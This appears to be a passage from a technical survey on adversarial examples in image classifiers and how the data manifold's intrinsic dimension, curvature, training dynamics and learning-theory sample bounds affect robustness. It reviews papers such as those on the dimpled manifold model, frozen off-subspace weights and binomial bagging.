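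They compared methods by their accuracy averaged over all budgets up to a maximum. On the two squares, Voronoi training scored 0.99 in codimension 10 and 0.92 in codimension 500, while ordinary adversarial training scored 0.94 and 0.87. The advantage was 0.05 in both cases, so the Voronoi cells improved robustness but did not slow its decline as codimension increased.

On MNIST, the Voronoi network kept 76.3% accuracy at a max-norm budget of 0.4, compared with 2.6% for the network of Madry and colleagues, whose training budget was 0.3. Their average accuracies were 0.81 and 0.67, respectively. Much of this difference comes from the smaller training budget. Ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 0.4 reached an average of 0.76 after 150 passes through the data, although it did worse than both other networks at budgets below 0.3. On CIFAR-10, Voronoi training and ordinary adversarial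 training both averaged 0.29, and the Voronoi network was less accurate on clean images. These figures come from only two gradient attacks, so stronger attacks might lower them.

### Curvature and attacks that leave the manifold

The covering conditions hold for both flat and curved manifolds, but on a curved manifold the adversary can take shortcuts. Suppose the data lie on a horseshoe, a circle of radius 1 with a small opening that leaves its two ends 0.2 apart, and the label changes at the middle of the arc. An adversary who starts at one end and must slide the input along the horseshoe has to move it about 3 to change its true label. If the adversary can jump to any other point on the horseshoe, a move of 0.2 to the other end is enough. If the adversary can also leave the horseshoe, 0.1 is enough, because the point midway between the ends can be reached from both, and any label a classifier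 gives it is wrong for one of them.

Against the best possible classifier, an adversary who can leave the manifold gains at most a factor of two in perturbation size over one who can only jump between points on it. Suppose a labelling of the manifold withstands every jump of up to 2ε. Inputs with different labels are then more than 2ε apart, so each input's label can be extended to all points within ε without conflict. The resulting classifier withstands every perturbation of up to ε in all D dimensions. On a flat subspace, the labelling only needs to withstand jumps of up to ε. This bound on the effect of curvature holds in any norm and does not depend on the codimension.

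For trained networks, the advantage of leaving the manifold is often larger. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) compares an unrestricted attack with versions restricted to on-manifold or off-manifold directions. The on-manifold attack needed perturbations 3.6 times as long as the unrestricted attack on MNIST, 6.2 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times as long on ImageNet. The off-manifold attack needed perturbations only 1% to 3% longer than the unrestricted one. The experiment used a flat approximation of the manifold around each image, so curvature does not explain the difference. The difference reflects where the networks' decision boundaries lie, which the next section covers.

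A different kind of curvature, positive Ricci curvature, helps an adversary who stays on the manifold. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) includes the case of classes spread uniformly over a manifold with this curvature, such as a sphere. If a classifier makes some errors on such a class, most points of the class are close to an error. The distance depends on the error rate and on the class's "natural noise level", which is about 1/√k for a k-dimensional sphere of radius 1. The relevant dimension is therefore again the intrinsic one.

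### On-manifold and normal parts of the risk

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, split a classifier's robust risk under Euclidean perturbations according to the direction of the attack. The on-manifold risk at budget ε is the probability that a fresh input has a misclassified point of the manifold within ε of it. The normal risk is the probability that some perturbation of length at most ε, perpendicular to the manifold at the input, causes an error. They proved that

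robust risk(ε) ≤ ordinary risk + normal risk(ε) + on-manifold risk(2ε) + nearby-normal risk(ε).

The bound holds for budgets small enough that every point in the tube has a unique nearest point on the manifold. This limit on the budget is smaller when the manifold curves more sharply. It is 1 for a circle of radius 1, and there is no limit for a flat manifold.

To see where the terms come from, suppose an attack of size at most ε moves a correctly classified input x to a misclassified point x′, and let x″ be the point of the manifold nearest to x′. If x″ is x itself, the attack is perpendicular to the manifold and counts towards the normal risk. Otherwise, x″ is no farther from x′ than x is, so it lies within 2ε of x. If the classifier mislabels x″, then x has an on-manifold attack at budget 2ε. If it labels x″ correctly, moving from x″ to x′ is a successful normal attack on x″. The nearby-normal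 risk is the probability of drawing an input that has neither a normal attack nor an on-manifold attack itself, but lies within 2ε of a point with a normal attack.

Zhang and colleagues showed that the bound would be false without this last term. In their example, the data lie on a line segment of length 1 in the plane and all have the same label. The decision boundary runs at height 1 above and below the segment, except in m narrow dips, each 1/m² wide, where it comes within ε/2. With ε = 0.2 and m = 100, the dips cover 1% of the segment, so the normal risk is 1%, and the ordinary and on-manifold risks are zero. But every input is within about 0.01 of a dip, so the adversary can move any input sideways to a dip and then up by just over 0.1. The robust risk is therefore 100%.

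If the normal risk is exactly zero, the nearby-normal risk is also zero, and the robust risk is at most the ordinary risk plus the on-manifold risk at 2ε. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training only against normal perturbations could therefore improve robustness without reducing accuracy. However, their own example shows that a very small normal risk does not by itself guarantee robustness. The training would also have to keep the remaining weak points from spreading across the manifold.

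An extended version of the paper, *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, tests the bound on networks for MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, approximates the data manifold. The researchers could not compute the nearby-normal risk, so they compared the robust risk with the sum of the other three terms. The sum was larger than the robust risk on FashionMNIST and SVHN, as the bound requires if the missing term is small. It was smaller on MNIST, and the experiment does not show whether this is because the nearby-normal risk is large there or because the searches for on-manifold and normal attacks missed many successful ones.

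*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) splits the risk differently, according to whether the network's internal features of the attacked input stay near those of its class. It bounds the off-manifold part by the probability that the data distribution assigns to off-manifold regions, which it assumes to be negligible. Even if this assumption holds, an adversary who chooses the perturbation after seeing the input can move every input into a region where the data distribution has zero probability, so the off-manifold part of the robust risk can still be close to one.

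## What ordinary training leaves undetermined off the data manifold

A nearest-neighbour classifier becomes robust once its examples cover the data manifold densely enough, because its rule also labels points off the manifold. Neural networks have no such explicit rule. Ordinary training adjusts a network's outputs on clean examples, which lie on or near the manifold, so it hardly constrains those outputs in directions in which the data don't vary, however many clean examples it uses.

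Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with one class around 1 and the other around −1. The classifiers sign(x₁) and sign(x₁ + 100x₂) give the same label to every point on the axis, so they have the same test accuracy and no number of clean examples can distinguish them. But a Euclidean adversary must move an input at 1 by a distance of 1 to fool the first classifier, and by only about 0.01 to fool the second. The same problem arises on any manifold, because we can add any function that is zero on the manifold to a network's output without changing its predictions on clean data.

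No finite number of examples therefore guarantees robustness if the learner may return any classifier that fits the clean data. A finite number that depends only on k can be enough if the learner also has a good way of choosing among these classifiers. Linear methods whose weights stay in the span of the data have a good way of choosing for Euclidean perturbations. For neural networks, the choice depends on details of training that have little to do with the number of examples.

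### Tilted boundaries and dimples

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial examples to class boundaries that pass close to the data manifold. The paper rejects an earlier explanation, that adversarial examples arise because networks are nearly linear in high dimensions, partly because linear models are not vulnerable to them on some classes of images.

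For linear classifiers, the tilt of the boundary depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With a very strong penalty, the classifier approaches a rule that assigns each input to the class with the nearer average. If the penalty is very weak, the classifier overfits the training data by tilting its boundary, and strong adversarial examples appear. This overfitting requires the data to vary at least slightly in the direction of the tilt.

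*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. The gradient of the loss is roughly perpendicular to the decision boundary, so without a tilt it would point along the manifold. This would explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people than those of ordinary networks.

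Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, distinguish adversarial examples on the manifold from unrestricted ones, which leave it. They found that robustness on the manifold is essentially ordinary generalization, while robustness to unrestricted attacks is independent of generalization. An on-manifold adversarial example could have appeared in the test set, so more clean data should make such errors rarer, but there is no comparable reason for it to remove off-manifold errors.

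*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* describes how a boundary could end up so close to the data. A network starts with a randomly oriented boundary. Training pushes the boundary towards and past each training image that is on the wrong side, and most of these pushes point off the manifold. After a few passes through the data, the boundary clings to the manifold. Training then slowly forms shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side. Steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold allow the dimples to be shallow, which makes them easier to form but leaves every image close to the boundary. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

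The paper shows both phases directly for a line in a plane and for a plane in three-dimensional space. For a CIFAR-10 network, it reports that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes and then fluctuated. The fall is consistent with clinging, but an average distance does not show the boundary's shape, and the distance was already small before training.

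The main rival explanation is that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but people do not notice. In the best-known evidence for this, Ilyas and colleagues used one network to turn images of each class into adversarial examples of another class, then trained a new network on these images with the wrong labels. The new network still classified many ordinary test images correctly.

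The dimpled manifold paper offers a geometric explanation using two classes, cats and guacamoles. The attack moves every cat image 2δ below the manifold and every guacamole image 2δ above it. If the fresh network's boundary passes within δ of each altered image, the original images fall on their correct sides. However, a flat boundary along the original manifold would separate the altered images with a margin of 2δ and leave the originals exactly on the boundary. The explanation therefore works only if training tends to produce a boundary that stays close to the training images.

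Each account may explain some cases. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that are aberrations of the classifier and reflect no property of the data distribution. Salvatore and colleagues object that off-manifold behaviour cannot be the full explanation either, because Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. But on ordinary networks, on-manifold attacks need perturbations several times as long as off-manifold attacks do, so this objection does not apply to the smallest perturbations.

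*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compares these explanations and treats the question as open. It also notes that a perturbation that fools one network often fools another. The dimpled manifold paper lists this transfer as its main unsolved problem.

### Weights that keep their random starting values

Melamed and colleagues proved that off-manifold fragility occurs in a simple case, where the data lie on a k-dimensional linear subspace V and the network has one hidden layer of m neurons:

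N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

The sign of N(x) is the predicted label. Each weight vector wᵢ starts as a random Gaussian vector with the standard variance of 1/D in every coordinate. Each output weight uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed during training. Gradient descent changes the wᵢ to reduce the logistic loss.

As in a linear model, gradient descent never changes the part of wᵢ orthogonal to V, written ŵᵢ, so this part keeps its random starting value. Its squared length is about (D − k)/D, which is close to 1 when k is small. It doesn't affect the model's output on clean inputs, so neither the training loss nor the test accuracy depends on it.

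An adversary can exploit these frozen parts. At a clean input x₀, the off-subspace part of the gradient of N is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active neurons, those for which wᵢ·x₀ is positive. If a of the m neurons are active, this is a sum of a independent random vectors, each with a squared length of about (D − k)/(mD). Melamed and colleagues proved that the off-subspace gradient has a length of at least

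√(a(D − k)/(2mD))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−(D−k)/16). For D = 3,072 and k = 20, with half of the neurons active, this is about 0.5. The sample size n does not appear in the bound, so it holds for a million training examples as well as for ten.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee a small adversarial perturbation, because neurons can switch on or off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the input in the direction given by the sum of the frozen parts of all neurons with negative output weights, minus the sum of those with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so this move raises the input to every negative neuron and lowers the input to every positive one, and the network's output must fall. To change a negative prediction into a positive one, the adversary moves in the opposite direction.

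The perturbation that flips the label has a Euclidean length of at most

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/b) · √(D/(D − k)),

where b is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current prediction. If b is a fixed share of m, the length is of order |N(x₀)|√(D/(D − k)). The direction is the same for every clean input, up to its sign, and only the length changes.

The factor √(D/(D − k)) has a modest effect on the perturbation's length. In 3,072 dimensions it is 1.69 for k = 2,000 and 1.003 for k = 20, so lowering the intrinsic dimension a hundredfold shortens the perturbation by less than half. Increasing D at a fixed k hardly changes the perturbation's length, but the perturbation becomes smaller relative to the input, because an input with coordinates of about 1 has length √D. The output for the training examples nearest the boundary grows much more slowly with D than the input's length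 does, because training practically stops once their loss is small.

The theorem also requires a narrow network:

D − k ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²D).

For k = 20, this condition allows at most 8 hidden neurons for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and about 200 for inputs the size of a standard ImageNet photograph. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a limitation of their proof technique. The constants are also loose. If half of the neurons are active and half of those oppose the prediction, the bound is 45 times the output, while a CIFAR-sized input with coordinates of about 1 has a length of only 55.

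A direct estimate of the perturbation needed is much smaller. If the same a of the m neurons stay active, a move of length t in the chosen direction changes the output by about t·a/m. With half of the neurons active, a perturbation of about twice the output is enough to cancel it, so an output of 5 requires a length of about 10.

Melamed and colleagues suggest two remedies, both of which shrink the frozen weights:

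- **Smaller starting weights.** If each coordinate starts with a standard deviation of 1/(D√2) instead of 1/√D, the off-subspace gradient is at most 1/√D. For D = 3,072, this means starting weights 78 times smaller.
- **Weight decay.** This common form of regularisation multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. The data never push the off-subspace parts back up, so after T steps they have shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T.

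With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, weight decay takes about 87,000 steps to give the same bound as the smaller starting weights. That is about 220 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Neither remedy uses additional data.

Experiments on a three-layer network tested the effect of dividing the first layer's starting weights by various factors. One dataset was a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and the other was MNIST projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to off-subspace and unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on robustness to attacks within the subspace.

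Frozen weights do not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, so something that the networks learn from the data must also play a part. Two networks with independent starting weights have independent fragile directions, which are almost orthogonal in thousands of dimensions. A perturbation along one network's fragile direction would therefore have little effect on the other.

### Fragility that survives convergence

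Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, point out that the frozen parts of the weights matter only because training stops early. If training continues indefinitely, the parts within the subspace keep growing while the frozen parts stay the same size, so the frozen parts' share of the network approaches zero.

In practice, training stops far short of this limit. In the network that Melamed and colleagues studied, the length of the off-subspace perturbation is proportional to the output. On an example with an output of 5, the logistic loss is about 0.007. Further training would have to raise the output to 50 to make the perturbation ten times as long, and the loss there is about 2 × 10⁻²². Haldar and colleagues accept that starting weights still matter in finite training, but look for a cause that would remain after convergence.

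In their model, the data form q clusters, each with its own label. Each cluster's points vary around a mean of length √k in a shared k-dimensional subspace. A random Gaussian offset, with variance τ² in each of the D coordinates, shifts each cluster as a whole, and every point also has a small amount of noise. Training both layers of the two-layer network to convergence makes each neuron's weights a combination of the training inputs, so the weights contain parts of the offsets.

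Haldar and colleagues proved that the trained network classifies clean inputs correctly with high probability but has adversarial perturbations orthogonal to the shared subspace. If the smaller class contains a share s of the clusters, the Euclidean length of such a perturbation is at most of order

k/(sτ√(q(D − k))),

and its max-norm is at most of order k√(log(D − k))/(sτ(D − k)). Their assumptions allow τ² to be at most of order k/D, which makes the offsets about as long as the cluster means. The table gives the bounds for that case when D is much larger than k and the two classes have equal numbers of clusters. It omits constant factors.

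| Direction of the attack | Euclidean length | Max-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal to the shared subspace | √(k/q) | √(k log D/D) |
| Within the shared subspace | √(k/q) | √k |

The Euclidean length levels off as D grows, and only the max-norm tends to zero, as it does whenever a vector of fixed length spreads over more coordinates. In the simulations, which used randomly oriented subspaces, the max-norm of the attacks within the subspace also tended to zero.

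The main difficulty with this model is that the directions outside the shared subspace also carry information about the label. The adversary moves the input along the sum of the off-subspace offsets, each multiplied by its cluster's label. A linear classifier could use this same sum as its weights. For a clean input, the input's own offset would contribute about (D − k)τ² toward the correct label, and the other offsets together would contribute about √(q(D − k))τ² with random sign. With ten clusters (q = 10) and D − k = 1,900, the first contribution is about 14 times the second, so the classifier would label clean inputs almost perfectly without using the shared subspace.

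The offsets are therefore a second source of label information, faint in each coordinate but strong in total. Apart from the small noise, all the data, including the offsets, lie in a subspace of at most k + q dimensions. Without the offsets, we return to the setting of Melamed and colleagues, in which the off-subspace weights become negligible at convergence. The theorem thus shows that networks rely on faint label information that an adversary can reverse with a small perturbation. Such information is closer to a non-robust feature than to a direction in which the data do not vary. The result is also consistent with adversarial examples transferring between networks, because two networks trained on the same data learn the same offsets.

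The theorem also requires the cluster means to be nearly orthogonal relative to several error terms. With the paper's constants, this is possible only if k is above about two million. Estimates of k for image collections are mostly below 100, so the evidence for images has to come from the experiments.

### Padded digits and larger photographs

Haldar and colleagues raised D without changing the digits by adding a uniform grey border to MNIST images. With a border of P pixels, D is (28 + 2P)², so it grows from 784 without a border to 1,156 for P = 3 and 2,304 for P = 10. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and attacked them with Euclidean and max-norm perturbations. Wider borders made the networks less robust. As the border widened, the Euclidean perturbation needed to cause a given loss of accuracy shrank at first and then levelled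 off. Fashion-MNIST images showed a similar pattern under max-norm attacks.

A grey border that is the same in every image, like a black one, changes neither the best achievable robust risk nor the number of examples needed to reach it. The added fragility comes from how the networks were trained, which is direct evidence that ordinary training handles uninformative coordinates badly.

The experiment does not test the cluster-offset theorem, however, because a constant border gives every cluster the same offset. The networks also trained for only ten passes or until the loss reached 0.02, well short of convergence, so leftover effects of the starting weights could also explain the result. In the simulations, smaller starting weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly. But the offsets in the simulated data carried label information, so the simulations do not establish the cause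 in the border experiment.

In another experiment, Haldar and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard network, on photographs of dogs and churches at three resolutions. They trained for 20 passes at each resolution, with 30 random starts. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy on clean images. The table gives two of the paper's estimates of the intrinsic dimension.

| Pixels per side | D | k, maximum likelihood | k, two nearest neighbours |
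|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| 320 | 307,200 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

The estimates of k rose by less than 10% while D grew 25-fold, and the networks became more vulnerable to max-norm attacks with each increase in resolution. However, as in the experiment of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, sharper photographs contain new detail, some of which may be faint but useful for telling dogs from churches. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of empty directions from that of faint label information.

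### Slow learning in low-variance directions

Removing empty dimensions with methods such as principal component analysis has not made networks robust in practice, as it should if those dimensions were the main cause of their vulnerability. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) starts from this puzzle and uses "off-manifold" for directions in which the data vary little, even if these directions help to identify the class.

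They illustrate the idea with birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less but distinguishes the remaining cases. A classifier that uses both features can be accurate and robust. Gradient descent learns to use wing length quickly and the beak slowly, so the classifier may reach high accuracy long before its decision boundary is far from the data.

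Training is slow in the low-variance directions because the step size is limited by the high-variance ones. The loss curves most sharply in high-variance directions, where too long a step makes training unstable, and a step short enough to avoid this is much too short for the flat, low-variance directions. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, Haldar and colleagues derived that the number of steps is proportional to the square of the ratio between the data's standard deviations along and off the manifold. If the standard deviation is 100 times as large along the manifold as off it, the low-variance weights take on the order of 10,000 times as many steps. The curvature also depends on the distance between the class means, so the slowdown should be this severe only if the classes lie close together in the low-variance directions.

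Slow learning in the low-variance directions matters only when the classes overlap along the manifold. If they do not overlap there, the high-variance directions are enough to separate them, and training quickly finds a stable boundary. If they overlap slightly, the loss soon falls to the lowest value possible without the low-variance directions. Further progress is slow, and people may stop training because the loss already looks small. More examples would not help, because the existing ones already contain the necessary information and the network only needs more training time.

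Haldar and colleagues tested this by training ordinary networks for far longer than usual. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the training loss was close to zero after about ten passes through the data, but measured robustness kept rising for up to 1,000 passes. It rose faster with a second-order method, which adapts its steps to the curvature of the loss. At a max-norm budget of 0.3, the second-order networks kept about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 4,000 passes with the first-order method Adam kept about 60% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Networks with batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals, gained nothing from longer training.

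The CIFAR-10 result would be remarkable, since ordinary networks usually have a robust accuracy of zero at this budget. But these figures come from projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the gradient of the loss. After thousands of passes, the network can be so confident that this gradient is almost zero, which weakens the attack, as it did in the experiment on parallel squares. Establishing how much of the gain is real would require attacks that do not depend on the size of the gradient.

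Adversarial training fits this account too. It spreads the training inputs by up to ε in every direction, including those in which clean data hardly vary. This raises the variance in those directions, so the network learns the corresponding weights sooner. Adversarial training also constrains the network off the manifold without new labelled images.

### How much of image space a network labels confidently

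Salvatore and colleagues studied how networks behave far from the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network confidently assigns to that class. The noise images described in the previous section are samples from this set.

They measured how widely the samples vary with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

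(Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².

The participation ratio equals 10 if ten directions have the same variance and the others have none. The previous section's figures of about 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which had no robust accuracy, and about ten for natural images are participation ratios. Another estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for natural images.

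Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because the images a network assigns to a class, which form the class's perceptual manifold, fill nearly all the dimensions of image space. If the images a network calls "cat" do this, every picture of a dog should be close to one of them. They support the argument with a simple model in which the perceptual manifold is a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from a few to 3,072, the average squared distance to it from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50.

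They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and random images were farther from those manifolds. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of around 250, about 25 times that of natural images. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, the samples looked like recognisable horses, dogs or deer instead of noise.

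This correlation supports the view that ordinary training leaves most of image space unconstrained and that robust networks are confident on a narrower range of images. It does not establish that high dimension causes fragility, because all 18 networks came from a public collection and differ in many respects, including how they were trained. Adversarial training could raise robustness and shrink the confident regions without either change causing the other.

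Fragility could also raise the measured dimension through the sampling procedure. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the uniform noise the sampler starts from, so its samples are still nearly random noise and vary in almost all 3,072 dimensions. For the most robust networks, the sampler had to move the noise by a squared distance of about 600. That is more than twice the noise's total variance, which is D/12, or 256 for CIFAR-10 images, so these samples could become much more alike.

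A control experiment is consistent with this concern. Salvatore and colleagues also sampled images for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The images that CLIP matched strongly to a string of meaningless letters varied in as many dimensions as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

The confidence threshold may add to the correlation. Robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on natural images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. A 90% threshold for both therefore selects unusually strong examples for robust networks and routine ones for ordinary networks.

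Dimension alone also does not determine distance. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so every image in the set is surrounded by a small ball of similar images that are also in the set. Strictly speaking, every non-empty perceptual manifold therefore has all D dimensions, including those of robust networks. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over these dimensions, so a tiny ball has the highest possible ratio but can be far from almost every image. Researchers could test whether the spread itself matters by training otherwise identical networks with and without a penalty on the spread and comparing their robust accuracy.

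## Guarantees for arbitrary distributions and the exponential cost in intrinsic dimension

Most of the sample requirements so far hold for particular distributions, such as two Gaussian classes. Learning theory also has guarantees for every distribution. These depend on how many different labellings the learner's family of classifiers can produce, rather than directly on k or D. That quantity can be as large as D even when the data lie on a line, and for flexible families it can be exponential in k.

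### VC dimension

The VC dimension v of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points to which the family can give every possible labelling. The standard example is the family of halfspaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary. In the plane the boundary is a straight line, and lines can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways. No four points allow all 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. So v is 3 in the plane. In D dimensions it is D + 1, which is 3,073 for CIFAR-10 images.

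If some classifier in the family makes no errors, ordinary learning needs on the order of v/α examples to reach an error of α. If none does, it needs on the order of v/α² examples to come within α of the family's best error. No method can beat these numbers by more than a constant factor on every distribution. To see why v matters, suppose the inputs are D points, one on each coordinate axis. Halfspaces can label these points in any way, so the labels of some points reveal nothing about the others, and the learner has to see a constant fraction of the D points.

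### Binomial bagging

In 2019 Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro constructed a family with v = 1, and an adversary, for which no method that returns a single member of the family can learn robustly. Such methods include picking the member that fails under attack on the fewest training examples, which adversarial training approximates. The three researchers also found a method that combines many members and always works, but the number of examples in their guarantee could grow exponentially with v.

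Two papers removed this exponential growth in 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved in August that order v/α examples are enough when the family contains a perfectly robust classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved the same result independently and also found the optimal rate for the general case. If R* is the lowest robust risk in the family, their method has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a robust risk of at most

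R* + C·(√(R*(v + log(1/δ))/n) + (v + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant. When R* is zero this gives v/α examples, and in general it gives at most v/α², as in ordinary learning. The result holds for any perturbation map, the rule that lists what the adversary can turn each input into, provided the learner knows the map. The perturbations don't have to be small.

Both methods take a majority vote over many classifiers. A single fitted classifier can be right on almost all perturbations of a fresh input and still fail, because the adversary needs only one that it gets wrong. Classifiers fitted to different samples tend to err on different perturbations, so the majority can be right on every perturbation. Montasser proved that, on average over fresh inputs, even the worst perturbation fools only a share of about v/n of the fitted classifiers, up to logarithmic factors.

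Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, binomial bagging, fits one classifier to every subset of the training examples. A random subset amounts to a coin toss for each example, hence the name. To bound the error when a perfectly robust classifier exists, they hold out one of n examples, train on the other n − 1 and attack the held-out example. They do this for each example in turn and count the failures, q. The proof that q is at most 60v, however large n is, has five steps:

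1. For each failure, choose a perturbed point where the vote was wrong. At least half of the subsets without that example gave a classifier that is wrong there. These make up at least a quarter of all subsets.
2. The average classifier is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q chosen points. That requires at least one subset in 16 to give a classifier that is wrong at q/5 points or more.
3. Each classifier is right on every perturbation of every example in its own subset. If it is wrong at a chosen point, its subset must lack the corresponding example.
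4. Consider all the subsets whose classifiers have the same pattern of right and wrong answers at the q points, with at least q/5 wrong. They all lack the same q/5 or more examples, so they make up a share of at most 2^(−q/5) of all subsets.
5. On q points, a family of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v different patterns if q is at least v. Together these patterns must cover one subset in 16, so (eq/v)^v · 2^(−q/5) must be at least 1/16. For q above 60v it is smaller than that.

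A held-out example has the same distribution as a fresh one, so the expected robust risk after training on n − 1 examples is at most 60v/n. For halfspaces on CIFAR-10 inputs, this bound falls to 1% at about 18 million examples. The constant is loose and the bound holds even for the worst distribution, so it does not predict how many examples are needed for a given dataset.

Fitting a classifier to all 2ⁿ subsets is impossible in practice, but a random selection of them is enough. The number of fits depends on the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. This dimension is about v for halfspaces but as large as 2^(v+1) − 1 for some families. Montasser proved that for such families, no method that learns about the family only through robust fits can succeed with fewer fits than the dual dimension, even with unlimited data. In these cases robustness requires more computation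 but not more examples.

The √D gap of Schmidt and colleagues is consistent with these theorems because ordinary learning needs unusually few examples in their Gaussian model. In the worst case, learning a halfspace takes a number of examples proportional to D even without an adversary, far more than the ε²√D that robust learning takes in the Gaussian model.

A worst-case guarantee therefore cannot show that robust learning needs few examples on a particular dataset. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that even for a fixed family and perturbation map, the number of examples needed can be much smaller than their bound, and they leave open how to characterise that number.

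### Where the intrinsic dimension enters

Montasser points out that his result removes the ambient dimension D from an earlier bound, which grew with the product of v and D. That bound applied when the learner only had to match the best classifier against a slightly larger perturbation budget. But for halfspaces v is D + 1, so the number of examples in the new bound is still proportional to D.

Low-dimensional data alone do not change this. If the data lie on a k-dimensional subspace V, halfspaces can produce every labelling of at most k + 1 data points, so ordinary learning needs only order k/α examples. But step 5 of the proof counts labellings of perturbed points, which can lie anywhere the adversary can reach. If the adversary can move inputs slightly in every direction, these include D + 1 points for which halfspaces can produce every labelling.

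For an arbitrary perturbation map, robust learning can need this many examples. Suppose the data lie on a line (k = 1), with D − 1 positions to the right of the origin and D − 1 to the left. Inputs on the right are labeled positive and those on the left negative. The adversary can leave an input unchanged or move it from the i-th position on either side to the same point zᵢ, one unit from the origin along an axis perpendicular to the line. For each i, a coin toss decides whether the distribution contains the right-hand input or the left-hand one.

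A few examples are enough for ordinary accuracy. A perfectly robust halfspace exists, because halfspaces can label the points zᵢ in any way while separating right from left. But the correct label of zᵢ depends on the i-th coin toss, which the learner can discover only by seeing the i-th input. Robust learning therefore needs on the order of D examples, even though the data are one-dimensional.

Norm-bounded perturbations do not have this freedom. They only shift a flat boundary within V, so for linear classifiers the number of samples needed for robust learning depends on k, as the earlier bound based on the work of Dobriban and colleagues shows. The distribution-free theorem does not give this smaller sample requirement because its proof does not use the shape of the perturbation sets.

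A learner that knows V can lower v by projecting every input onto V before applying a halfspace. The label of any D-dimensional point then depends only on its projection, so v is k + 1 for every perturbation map. With k = 20, the bound 60v/n reaches 1% at 126,000 examples instead of 18 million, and the number of fits that bagging needs falls in about the same proportion. The learner must fix V before looking for a classifier, because if it could choose any subspace along with the halfspace, it could produce every halfspace in D dimensions, and v would be D + 1 again.

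Projecting can increase the lowest robust risk in the family. In the example with the points zᵢ, orthogonal projection sends all of them to the origin, so every projected halfspace gives them the same label. The learner quickly finds the best projected halfspace, but even that one fails on about half of the inputs. Under Euclidean perturbations, orthogonal projection does not increase this risk. For other norms, there is a projection that lengthens perturbations by a factor of at most √k.

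### Regression under attack

Halfspaces are a very restricted family. At the other extreme, a learner may know only that the quantity it predicts varies smoothly with the input. The sharpest results for this case are for regression, where the learner predicts a number f(x) from noisy examples.

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, measure the largest difference between f at the true input and the prediction at the perturbed input. They proved that the lowest achievable value of this robust error, for the hardest function in a family, is of the same order as the sum of two terms:

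- the lowest achievable error without an adversary, at the worst input;
- half the largest variation of f among the true inputs that could lie behind a single perturbed input.

Both terms are unavoidable. The first remains because the adversary can leave the input unchanged. The second remains because the adversary may be able to move two inputs with different values of f to the same point z. Any prediction at z is then wrong for at least one of them by at least half the difference between those values.

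A simple method achieves the sum. The learner first estimates f in the ordinary way. Given an input z, it then finds the highest and lowest estimates among all inputs that could have become z, and predicts their midpoint. In simulations with two input coordinates, this midpoint rule lowered the robust error of a standard local regression method.

More data reduce only the first term. The second is the lowest error possible for someone who knows f exactly. The midpoint method's error exceeds this minimum by at most the ordinary worst-input error, so defending against the adversary requires no more samples than ordinary estimation at the worst input.

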